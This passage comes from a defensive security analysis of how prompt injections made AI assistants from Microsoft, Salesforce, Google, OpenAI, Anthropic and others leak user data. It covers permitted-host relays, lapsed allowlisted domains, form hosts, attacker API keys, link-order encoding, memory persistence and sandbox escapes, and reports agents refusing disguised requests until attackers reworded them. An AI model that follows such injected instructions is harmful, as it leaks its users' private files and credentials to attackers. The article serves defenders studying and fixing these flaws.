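Bing was already on the list that EchoLeak's discoverers published, and the host that Varonis used was one of the four that Bing Chat permitted in 2023. Microsoft had therefore permitted the host throughout, including after EchoLeak showed what a fetching service on a permitted host could do, though the image search might not have worked as a relay in earlier years.

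Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the 4 June advisory for CVE-2026-42824, rates the flaw critical. Its numerical score is only 6.5, partly because the victim has to click a link. Microsoft knew of no exploitation and had already fixed the flaw on its servers. Varonis advises developers to clean output when displaying it and to check their lists of permitted hosts for any that fetch addresses supplied by users.

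### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account. According to its documentation, it would ask for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But in May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without asking.

A message addressed only to the user could still leak private data, because it could contain external images. Outlook or Teams loaded these images when the user opened the message, and this sent the data out, possibly long after the agent had finished. A CSP on Copilot's own page could not have stopped the leak, because a different application loaded the images. The attacker therefore didn't need a permitted host as a relay.

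The attack could also leak far more data than fits into an address. Cowork can obtain download links that work for anyone without a login. If a manipulated agent put such a link into an image's address, the attacker could download the whole file. A limit on address length would therefore have to be very strict to help, because a short link can give access to a file of any size.

PromptArmor put the injection into a skill, a file of instructions that users can find online and upload to the agent. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious. The attack worked in all five trials, and it also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two models Cowork had been choosing between. Opus leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly for recent work. Five trials are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the approval rule had a practical gap. Cowork's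 activity log didn't show the contents of the message, so a user who checked the log would not have noticed the images.

PromptArmor published the problem as a design risk and reported no fix. It suggested that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, but this also stops people from opening the affected files in Word or Excel.

A separate flaw in Cowork did involve a relay. Cowork runs code in a sandbox that is supposed to block internet access. A service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and it accepted the address of the file to copy. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, malicious code in a skill could give this service any address on the internet.

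The service could relay data out in an address and bring back a file of new commands, so the attacker could look through the victim's mail and decide what to take next. The code kept running after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

### Why relays recur in large product families

SharePoint embeds content from other sites, Teams retrieves the content behind an address, Bing analyses pictures, and Cowork copies files, so each has an ordinary reason to fetch an address it receives. The developers of such a service usually worry that someone will use it to reach a company's internal systems. Requests to outside servers are normal for the service and become dangerous only when another team's assistant treats its host as a safe destination, which the service's developers may not know is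 happening.

The people who write the assistant's policy can easily tell whether Microsoft owns a host, but ownership doesn't determine what the host will do with a request. An entry that covers all subdomains also permits services built after it was written.

The risk also grows with the number of services a policy permits. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy covers 100 services and each independently has a 2% chance of fetching any address it receives. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Carefully checking most services therefore isn't enough, because an attacker needs only one relay. Microsoft closed the relay in Teams, but Varonis found one in another service.

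A narrower policy would help. Kokatsu's *Piloting Edge Copilot* describes a policy for the Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser that permits specific endpoints or origins. Since a CSP can include a path, a policy could permit the part of Bing that serves generated pictures and block its image search. Developers would have to update the policy whenever a service moved its files, which may explain why broad entries are common.

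Microsoft could also require signed addresses in the services that fetch content for its own pages, as GitHub's Camo does. Those services would then refuse an address that a model had just written. This wouldn't work for Bing's image search, which is meant to accept addresses from anyone. A function like that is safer on a host that no assistant's policy permits.

### What Microsoft blocks and what it tries to detect

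Microsoft (2025) published an account of its defences in July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

Microsoft relies on probabilistic defences to recognise injected text. These include instructions in the system prompt, a classifier called Prompt Shields, and Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft acknowledges that some injections will get through and that nobody yet knows how to detect them deterministically.

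Microsoft aims to block the resulting leaks deterministically. It says that after Rehberger reported an image leak, it blocked the technique, looked for variants, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Companies can also use permissions and sensitivity labels to keep Copilot from accessing particular files. For risks that neither approach covers well enough, Microsoft relies on the user's approval. According to its Copilot documentation, Microsoft also removes outbound channels the product doesn't need and requires approval for actions that could send content out, such as sending an email.

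This is a sensible division, but the guarantee covers only the cases that a rule anticipates. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed was also deterministic, and it missed the rarer notation every time. Rehberger's font leak and SearchLeak both came after Microsoft's statement. A rule against images existed in both cases, but the font leak used a type of file that the rule didn't cover, and SearchLeak sent data out at a moment when the rule didn't apply. Cowork's approval rule had a similar gap because it assumed that a message to the user couldn't send anything out.

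Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, and it gives data exfiltration as an example. Even so, it declined to classify the Copilot Chat image leak that Checkmarx reported in October 2025 as a vulnerability. In the demonstration, an image address carried an access key for Anthropic's Claude out of a programmer's development environment. Microsoft replied that the attack required non-default steps, that the behaviour did not reproduce reliably, that the product displayed warnings, and that users are expected to review and trust the code they choose to run. It did pass the report to its engineers to see whether they could make the behaviour more transparent.

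The argument about trusted code fits this case poorly, because a programmer who trusts their own project doesn't necessarily trust every page the agent reads. According to Checkmarx, the agent only had to consult an online resource that the attacker controlled, such as an article. The argument is stronger when the injection is part of the project itself. In Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, also from 2025, the instructions were in a file's name, and the vendor again answered that the editor's Workspace Trust feature, which asks users whether they trust a project, should deal with the problem.

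## Domain allowlists in Agentforce, Superhuman, Antigravity and Claude Cowork

Microsoft's allowlists failed because permitted hosts passed requests on to other servers. In Agentforce, Superhuman, Antigravity and Claude Cowork, the attacker needed no relay because a permitted destination could be used to collect data. Each product applied its allowlist as written, but the list contained one entry that was a mistake.

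### Agentforce: a domain that had expired

Agentforce is Salesforce's agent for customer records. Many companies have a Salesforce form on their website for prospective customers, and Salesforce stores each submission as a "lead". In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma submitted a form with instructions for the agent in the description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the lead, the agent put other leads' email addresses into an image URL.

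Salesforce's Content Security Policy (CSP), reproduced in full in Noma's *ForcedLeak* (2025), allowed images from 22 hosts or groups of hosts. One entry named a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser then sent the email addresses to Noma's server, as the policy allowed. SecurityWeek describes the domain as a trusted Salesforce one, which is presumably why it was on the list. Its name suggests that it once served files for a content management system.

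Noma reported the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce regained the domain. According to Willison, it also checked and corrected its policy before adding a second list called Trusted URLs. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates enforcement of that list to 8 September, about two weeks before Noma published its findings.

Trusted URLs acts before the CSP does. Before the browser displays an answer, Salesforce replaces every address that the customer's administrator has not listed with a placeholder. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that this includes addresses inside HTML and stylesheets. Salesforce also removes links, which a user might click and which an image policy does not cover. The agent's tools need other protection, and Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that by August 2025 it had begun requiring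 a person to confirm actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. An OECD incident entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), still describes data leaving Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio despite patches.

The new list can also contain a bad entry. Salesforce advised customers to add any outside sites their agents need, and Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) mentions Google's feedback forms as an example. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a setup guide for a related product, gives the sample entry `docs.google.com`, the host through which Superhuman leaked its users' email. Administrators can choose separately whether to let images load from a trusted address, and PromptArmor advises against allowing this unless the agent must show images from there.

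### Superhuman: a host that stores form answers

Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. In December 2025, PromptArmor sent a test account an email containing a prompt injection and then asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. The recipient did not have to open the email. The assistant put the contents of other messages into the address of a markdown image, and the browser loaded it.

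Superhuman's CSP would have blocked an image from PromptArmor's own server, but it permitted `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's creator can make a link that contains an answer and submits it when loaded. The browser loaded such a link as an image and received no image, but Google saved the text in the form's responses, where the form's owner could read it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that one reply could carry the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40.

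Browsers load images with GET requests, which are meant only for reading data. A reviewer who assumes that these requests never store data on the server would consider the Google host harmless.

PromptArmor does not explain the entry, but an email program probably needs it to show content from Google documents. Google was a trustworthy owner of the permitted host, both here and when Google Analytics undermined GitHub's policy, but it let anyone open an account there and read the data that arrived.

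Superhuman received the report on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025, and disabled the affected features on Monday. It deployed the first patch on Tuesday and others until 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published. Some of the patches addressed channels that the image allowlist did not cover. The assistant's web search could open any address, so an attacker could have used their own server instead of Google Forms. Superhuman Go, a newer product from the same company, displayed images from an attacker's domain.

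The form feature caused another leak a few months later. *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how an email containing a prompt injection made Codex display an image that submitted the user's other emails to a Google form. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026 and published it a month later, after OpenAI had fixed it. It is unclear whether Codex had an image allowlist at the time, but one that permitted Google's document host would not have prevented the leak.

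### Antigravity: a logging service on the default list

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, in November 2025. One of the agents can operate a browser, mainly to test the application that the user is building. Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes two checks on where this browser may go:

- **A blocklist on Google's servers:** The browser asks a Google service whether the host is dangerous. If the service does not respond, the browser refuses access.
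- **An allowlist on the user's computer:** This is a text file, which users can fill with a default set of addresses when they install the program. If the agent tries to open an address that isn't in the file, the user sees an "always allow" button that adds it.

Antigravity's default allowlist included Webhook.site, a public request-logging service that makes it easy to collect stolen data. Google has not explained why, but may have included it because programmers use it for debugging.

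In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asked for help with a programming task and pointed the agent to an online guide that contained hidden instructions. The agent collected some source code and the user's access keys for Amazon's cloud, put them in a web address on the logging service, and opened that address. The demonstration required the browser feature to be on and otherwise used the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. The logging service was evidently not on the blocklist, since the blocklist overrides the allowlist and would have stopped the visit.

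A separate rule should have kept the agent from reading the keys. It blocked Antigravity's file reader from opening the file that contained them, but it didn't cover the terminal, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command.

Google said it already knew about such leaks. It warned new Antigravity users about data exfiltration, and its page for security researchers listed leaks through the browser agent as known issues that it was working to fix and paid no rewards for reporting. In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, Google wrote that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". Because Google already knew about such leaks, PromptArmor published the flaw without first reporting it privately. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google began documenting the issues only after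 researchers started reporting them, and some had been known since May 2025 in Windsurf, the editor Antigravity is based on.

A warning is weak protection in a program designed to run several agents in the background while the user does something else. Removing one line from the default list would have blocked this route with little inconvenience, since a programmer who needs the logging service can add it. Agentpedia's unofficial *Antigravity Security Guide* describes the service as still on the list in spring 2026.

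### Claude Cowork: a service that accepts any customer's key

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work and a different product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only a few outside domains. One of these domains hosts Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude. Customers can also upload files through the API, and the files go to the account whose key is sent with the upload.

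Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor published an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of property documents and uploaded a file whose hidden instructions contained the attacker's API key. Cowork used that key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records the same way in another test.

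Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in Claude's chat product in October 2025. The default network setting there was called "Package managers only". A package manager is a program that downloads software components, but the first entry on the setting's allowlist was Anthropic's API, which is not a package manager. Anthropic presumably included it so that code in the sandbox could call Claude. A user who relied on the setting's name would not have expected the sandbox to send files to other people's accounts.

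Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* puts the upload limit at 30 megabytes per file. That is about 20,000 times what fits in a URL with 2,000 free characters, and an agent can upload more than one file. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, apparently because they contained a visible key, before he found a version that worked.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. Five days later it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the closure on a process mistake. The flaw was still unfixed when Cowork appeared. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it would update the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The only date for a fix comes from a personal blog, Rentier Digital's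 *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, which dates a partial patch to mid-February 2026.

Rehberger's proposed fix was to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A list of domains can't express this rule because legitimate and malicious uploads go to the same host, use the same function, and differ only in the key. The key is inside the encrypted request, so the software that enforces the rule has to either read the request or attach the user's own key.

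### Questions for each entry

Each of these failures suggests something that a reviewer could have asked about the entry before permitting it.

Salesforce's policy stayed the same after control of a domain on its allowlist lapsed, so checking who controls a domain only when the policy is written is not enough. Attackers look for lapsed domains. The Hacker News reported in August 2026 that the security firm Infoblox had counted about 50,400 expired domains re-registered every day in the first half of the year, counting only endings such as ".com". Most have nothing to do with agents, but a lapsed domain is easy to find if it is on a published allowlist.

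The owner of a permitted host can see whatever the model writes into an address on that host. This is acceptable if the owner is the company itself or a supplier that already holds the data, but not if the host makes its record of requests available to anyone who signs up, as a logging service does.

**Does the domain store what it is sent?** The answer has to cover requests that appear only to read data. Loading an address on Google's document host can also save text, but only someone who knows how its forms work would notice, because the host appears to be just a source of content for a mail program.

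If many customers share a host and each request specifies whose account to use, allowlisting the host permits requests to all of their accounts, including the attacker's.

These questions come from the four cases, so they fit those cases but would miss other failures. Microsoft's relays show that a reviewer also has to ask whether a host will fetch an address it receives or redirect to it.

As an example, suppose that a small travel agency has an assistant that reads customers' emails and prepares itineraries. Its developers have permitted five destinations, none of which forwards requests:

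| Entry | Who controls it now? | Can strangers receive data there? | Does it store what it is sent? | Does access depend on the account? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `images.agency.example` | The agency | No | Only in the agency's logs | No | Keep |
| `summer-sale.example` | Nobody, since the registration ended | Yes, whoever registers it next | The next owner decides | No | Remove |
| `forms.example` | A survey company | Yes, anyone can create a form | Yes, as answers | Yes | Remove |
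| `*.filestore.example` | A storage company and its customers | Yes, on their own subdomains | Each customer decides | Yes | Narrow to the agency's subdomain |
| `api.translate.example` | A translation company | Yes, in their own accounts | Yes, it keeps documents | Yes | Permit only with the agency's key |

The agency owned the second domain during an old campaign and forgot about it. The survey company is reputable, but the agency loses nothing by removing its entry, because the assistant never has to load a form itself and staff can still send customers a link to the form.

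The storage entry was too broad. The agency's pictures are all on one subdomain, so the agency can allow only that subdomain, which is safe as long as it keeps its account there. The translation service is the hardest to permit safely. The agency can send translation requests through its own server, which discards any key the assistant supplies and adds the agency's key. A manipulated assistant could then still upload a customer's email for translation, but the text would go to the agency's account.

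Someone reviewing the allowlist has to know what each host does, but doesn't need information about the model or examples of attacks. They have to repeat the review when a domain registration comes up for renewal or a supplier adds a feature.

### What allowlists offer and what they cost

These four failures are weak evidence that allowlists don't work, because public disclosures are a biased sample. Researchers publish the lists they got past and rarely the attempts that a list stopped. The lists also limited the attackers, who could have used any server without them but instead had to find a permitted host where they could read data. Once they had found one, using it required $5 or a free account. A list with one such host therefore gives little protection against someone who has read the list.

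The strongest argument for allowlists is that they are deterministic. Willison considers a defence that stops 99% of attacks a failure in application security, because an attacker will keep trying until an attack gets through. When Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers in 2025, he called its option to allow only named domains much stronger than its other safeguards, provided none of those domains can be used for exfiltration. He called choosing such domains "a tricky proposition".

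People can also inspect an allowlist. Noma read Salesforce's policy in a header sent to every visitor's browser, and Rehberger found the API entry in Anthropic's documentation. Employees of Salesforce or Anthropic could have found those entries first. Nobody can inspect a model this way to find the wordings that will manipulate it. Fixing an allowlist is also more certain to work, because removing an entry closes that destination to every injection, whereas further training only makes some injections less likely to succeed.

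Allowlists take considerable work to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption. In a thread on the Google AI Developers Forum, an Antigravity user with hundreds of entries complained that the settings page accepted only one new address at a time. That many entries are unlikely to get a careful review, especially if the user added them mid-task with an "always allow" button. A default list spares users this work, but any mistake in it affects every computer that uses the list.

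An allowlist also protects only the traffic checked against it. Superhuman's image policy did not cover its web search, and Rehberger got data out of Antigravity through images and a tool for reading web pages, neither of which needed the browser agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that web search and web fetch in Cowork bypass the network controls. A company that restricts Cowork's sandbox to two domains therefore limits only the code that runs there, though it may believe it has limited the whole agent.

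How much a strict allowlist limits an agent's usefulness depends on the work. On Hacker News, one programmer argued that no useful list is possible, because it would have to exclude every site with text from the public, including GitHub and Wikipedia. This confuses the risk that a site contains an injection with the risk that an attacker can collect data through it. A Wikipedia article can contain an injection, but its author cannot read Wikipedia's request logs. Another programmer in the same thread wrote that their employer's AI coding tools have no access to the outside internet and that people find them very useful. Asked about internal documentation, the programmer said it is stored locally, next to the code.

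Coding agents and assistants that only answer questions about a company's own records can often work with a domain allowlist, but an assistant for researching the open web cannot, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need.

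## ChatGPT and Claude: fetching only addresses the model did not write

An assistant that researches the open web needs a safeguard that also works on sites that aren't on any list. OpenAI and Anthropic both check where an address came from rather than which domain it belongs to. ChatGPT and Claude may load pages on almost any site, but not at an address the model composed during the conversation. OpenAI adopted this rule about two years after its first, narrower fix.

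### ChatGPT's first check on images

Johann Rehberger reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. He emailed the company because it had no bug bounty programme yet. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he recalls that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem.

In December 2023, OpenAI added a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the chat window sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which reported whether it was safe to load. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) called this "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all external images instead. He expected attackers to find addresses that passed the check and still contained data.

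OpenAI had not published how its server decided which addresses to allow, so Rehberger worked out parts of the process by testing. He found several bypasses and presented them at Black Hat Europe in 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he had reported them to OpenAI that October. The leak had also become more serious since 2023, because a manipulated ChatGPT could by then reach the user's earlier chats and stored memories as well as the current conversation.

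The check also protected only the products that used it. The iPhone app lacked it at first, and so did the Mac app.

In 2023, Rehberger guessed that OpenAI might be checking Bing's search index to see whether images already existed. He was wrong about Bing, but OpenAI later based its main defence on much the same idea.

### ShadowLeak

The url_safe check applied to images in the chat window, but ChatGPT soon gained other ways to send requests. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. It browses the web and reads connected accounts such as Gmail to write long reports, sending its requests from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser.

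In June 2025, the security firm Radware reported that a single email could make Deep Research leak personal details from the user's mailbox. The user only had to ask for a report on their email, and the agent would open an address that contained the details. No image was involved, so a check in the chat window could not have stopped the leak. The user's employer could not have seen the request on its own network.

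Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the agent recognised and refused several disguised versions of the request before the researchers found one that worked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 injection that closely resembles ShadowLeak and says it succeeded in 50% of tests. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Both can be true because an attacker can keep rewording an email until a version works.

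OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware had seen no sign that criminals used it. After the fix, ChatGPT could open an address only in the exact form it had received, and would not add anything to it even when told to.

### ZombieAgent

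Under this restriction, the model could no longer write private data into an address, but it could still choose which addresses to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplied ready-made addresses. ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out private text, much as Copilot chose among signed images in CamoLeak. The restriction did not apply because ChatGPT had not changed any of the addresses.

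Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI closed the ShadowLeak case. Three days later, Radware sent OpenAI an improved version that it says worked every time.

The researchers also made the leak permanent. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory after a connector (a link to an outside account such as Gmail) in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then a connector. A malicious file could plant an instruction in the memory, and in every later conversation ChatGPT would read the attacker's email and leak data before answering the user.

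OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, and Radware's findings became public in January 2026. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a public index or the user supplied it. An attacker can no longer use a set of addresses invented for one email, because no index contains them yet.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

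OpenAI explained the new rule later that month, in a blog post and a paper called *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, who wrote the post, start from the premise that an address already public independently of any conversation is much less likely to contain that user's private data. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler scans public web pages and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
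2. When an agent is about to load an address without a click, the software looks for that address in the crawler's records.
3. If the records contain exactly the same address, the agent loads it.
4. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning first.

An address that the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that conversation, as far as Rehberger can tell.

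Suppose a user asks for a museum's opening hours. The crawler has recorded `museum.example/hours`, so ChatGPT can open it. If an injection makes the model add a sentence from the user's email to the end of that address, the domain is still the museum's, but the crawler has not recorded the longer address, so ChatGPT can't load it silently. The software doesn't have to find the sentence or recognize it when disguised, which the filter in Rahman and Kim's experiment failed to do.

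OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but rejected it because many reputable sites have redirects, so a request that starts on a trusted domain can end up on an attacker's server. A strict list would also cause frequent false alarms, because people visit many sites besides the best-known ones, and users who see many warnings learn to click through them.

The failures of domain allowlists support OpenAI's choice to require an exact match. EchoLeak, which used a relay, and the Superhuman attack, which used a form host, both worked because the policy allowed every address on a permitted host, including addresses with private text in them. An exact match blocks those addresses regardless of what the host would do with them. An address in the index may still redirect to an attacker, but it contains nothing from the conversation for the first server to pass on.

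Attackers also need more preparation than they did with GitHub's image proxy. GitHub signs an address for anyone who submits it, whereas OpenAI's crawler has to find the address on the public web. This only delays attackers, since anyone who runs a large website probably already has plenty of indexed pages.

A page published this morning, a page behind a login or a list of flights for particular dates will often be missing from the index, so under this rule the agent has to find another source or interrupt the user. OpenAI says the safeguard should stop an agent from quietly leaking user data through an address, but that it doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy or free of prompt injections.

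### Where OpenAI applies the check

In March 2026, Spânu and Shadwell listed the places where OpenAI uses this check, which they call Safe Url. It covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, which run small programs inside ChatGPT, have a similar safeguard, a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

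The March post describes Safe Url more broadly than the January one, as a way to detect when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. Searches need something broader than an index because the model composes nearly every query, and a rule that accepted only previously recorded queries would make search useless. The post doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides whether a query contains private information. That decision is presumably less reliable than an exact match because it requires interpreting the text.

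OpenAI justifies the approach by comparing an agent to a customer service employee. A company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so its software limits how much any employee can refund. OpenAI likewise expects some injections to succeed and limits what a deceived agent can send. It has less confidence in "AI firewalls", programs that classify incoming text as harmless or malicious. It argues that recognising a well-developed injection is as difficult as recognising a lie, and that the program often lacks the necessary context.

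### Claude's web fetch rule

Anthropic had introduced a simpler rule in September 2025 with its web fetch tool for developers. Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists the permitted sources: the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer runs, and the results of earlier searches and fetches. Claude can't fetch an address that appears only in its own output.

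Anthropic needs no crawler for this, and Claude can read a page that went online a minute ago. But the rule doesn't require the address to be public. The two rules therefore treat the same address differently:

| Where the address comes from | ChatGPT | Claude, with the API's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Loads | Loads |
| A web search returned it | Loads if the index contains it | Loads |
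| An email contained it, and the developer's mail tool returned the text | Loads if the index contains it | Loads |
| A page that the agent fetched earlier linked to it | Loads if the index contains it | Loads |
| The model composed it | Refused or shown to the user | Refused |

The email row also applies to ordinary tracking pixels. A crawler is unlikely to have seen a pixel's unique address, so ChatGPT would not load it silently. Claude's rule would permit the fetch, which would tell the sender that someone had processed the message.

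When the tool appeared, Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications paste outside content into the user's message. An attacker's address in that content then counts as one the user supplied. He still thought the ban on addresses written by Claude gave the most protection, because most such attacks depend on the model writing data into an address.

That ban has an exception, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese version of the fetch tool's documentation as of November 2026. By default, Claude may fetch an address that appears in the result of a developer's tool, even if Claude composed the address. This can happen when the tool runs Claude's code or quotes it in an error message. Developers can use the `url_sources` setting to exclude particular tools or all of them. Excluding code-running tools by default would be safer, but the software cannot easily tell which of a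 developer's tools run code, and other tools need to return addresses, such as one that searches a company's document archive.

Two other limits reduce the damage if an address the model composed gets through. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, so an accepted address can hold at most 1,500 bits at 6 bits per character. It also rejects an address that appears to contain a password or an access key, unless the developer's instructions or the user's message contained it.

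The rule governs only web fetch. In Claude Cowork, data left through a file upload from the sandbox, which never passed through this tool.

### The hole in Claude's rule

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could leak data from Claude's chat app without getting Claude to write an address. Claude could fetch any link on a page it had already fetched, and *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes the website Paul built to exploit this. Each page linked to further pages, and a false explanation on the site led Claude to follow a series of links that spelled out facts about the user. Paul's server received the user's name, home city and employer, which were available to Claude from earlier conversations.

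The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the page to check it would have seen nothing suspicious.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it has fetched. It did not pay Paul a bounty, saying its own staff had already found the problem. The fix removes the attacker's easiest way to supply a set of addresses, and it works however the page is worded. However, it also stops Claude from following a reference in an article unless a search also returns that address or the user pastes it in.

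The fix did not change the default for developers. The November documentation still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source, so a company that builds its own assistant on Claude has to turn them off through `url_sources`. Anthropic may have kept the default because many of its customers' agents read public pages and handle no private data. Its earlier English documentation warned of a "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. A developer who knows only about the fix in the chat app could easily assume that it applies everywhere.

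### Limits on repeat visits and on the number of requests

Under either rule, a manipulated model can still leak up to log₂ *N* bits each time it chooses among *N* permitted addresses. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this, according to Rehberger. He proposes caching responses briefly and banning repeat visits within a session.

Both remedies work best against an attacker with few addresses. Someone who has only a few dozen must reuse them to send more than a short text. An attacker with many addresses rarely needs to reuse one, so the number of requests the agent may make matters more.

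Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 permitted addresses and the agent may load ten different pages per session. There are 1,000 × 999 × … × 991, or about 2⁹⁹·⁶, possible sequences, so a session can leak at most 99.6 bits. Allowing repeats would raise the limit only to 99.7 bits, while halving the number of pages would halve it.

A session limit helps protect documents but not short secrets. About 100 bits is far too little for an email but enough for a random 16-character password, and a six-digit login code needs only two requests. To protect such a code, the developer would have to limit the agent to a single page, which would rule out most research tasks.

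What counts as a session also matters. Anthropic's tool has a setting, `max_uses`, that limits how many fetches Claude can make while working on one user message, but there is no limit by default. With a limit of ten, a conversation with five user messages could include 50 fetches, which in the example above could carry almost 500 bits. An instruction planted in the assistant's memory, as in ZombieAgent, can resume the leak in the next conversation. To stop a slow leak, a limit would therefore have to apply to the user's account over a longer period.

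Anthropic's tool may return a stored copy of a page by default, and developers can turn this off when they need fresh content. The stored copy hides only repeat visits, so it wouldn't have stopped Paul's site, where Claude kept moving to pages it had not visited before.

OpenAI's January post describes the agent loading the page itself. OpenAI could go further, because its crawler has already scanned public pages. The crawler could keep a copy of each page for the agent to read, as with fetching every image in advance through GitHub's proxy, so that the agent's choice of page would send no request to the site's owner. The agent would then read outdated prices and news, but many research questions concern pages that rarely change. The agent could use stored copies for those and request a live page only when the user needs current information.

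### Private data in public addresses

OpenAI assumes that a public address probably contains no private data. *The Silent Spill*, the study of about six million public URLs, helps to test this assumption. Ramadan and colleagues flagged about one URL in 500 as possibly exposing something sensitive. Of the 12,331 flagged URLs, 5,343 involved login credentials and similar tokens, the largest group. The researchers also found 83 access keys for software services and 12 open sessions for signing documents, including job offers.

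Many such addresses become public by accident. Mail services and company security systems often forward suspicious links, including ones from private emails, to scanning services such as URLScan.io and VirusTotal, which check them for malware and often list them in public reports. URLScan.io accounted for 63.5% of the flagged URLs.

The one-in-500 proportion doesn't apply to the web as a whole or to OpenAI's index. Ramadan and colleagues searched for particular keywords and for domains that handle payments, logins and documents, which makes sensitive addresses more common in their collection. But they also dropped every link that no longer worked, about 82% of the candidates at that stage, and a dead link can still contain someone's name or email address.

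Public addresses sometimes contain private data, but this barely weakens OpenAI's rule, because an address only has to be independent of the current conversation to prevent a leak. If a password-reset link is already in a public report, an attacker learns nothing new about the agent's user when the agent loads it, whether the link belongs to a stranger or to the user, since anyone can already read it there.

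Loading such a link could also cause harm by bringing a stranger's contract into the conversation or using up a reset link that works only once. OpenAI's check is not designed to prevent this. Anthropic's refusal to fetch addresses that appear to contain credentials would help with some of these links, but the address of a signing session may not appear to contain one.

### Asking the user

When an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT may show a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog includes a warning that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It also shows the address, which the user can copy or open.

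This warning is better than a silent request, because someone who sees their own email address in a link to an unknown site has a good reason to stop. But the user has to notice the data, and a manipulated model can disguise it. The warning also appears for harmless pages that the crawler hasn't found. If nearly all the warnings are false alarms, people will probably stop reading them. OpenAI raised the same objection to lists of trusted sites.

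OpenAI reduces the number of dialogs by letting the software send the agent to another source first. According to the March post, Safe Url can also show the user the information that would be transmitted. A person can judge "your home address will go to this site" much more easily than a long URL. However, the software can only show information it recognises, so the user won't see anything that is disguised well enough to get past the software.

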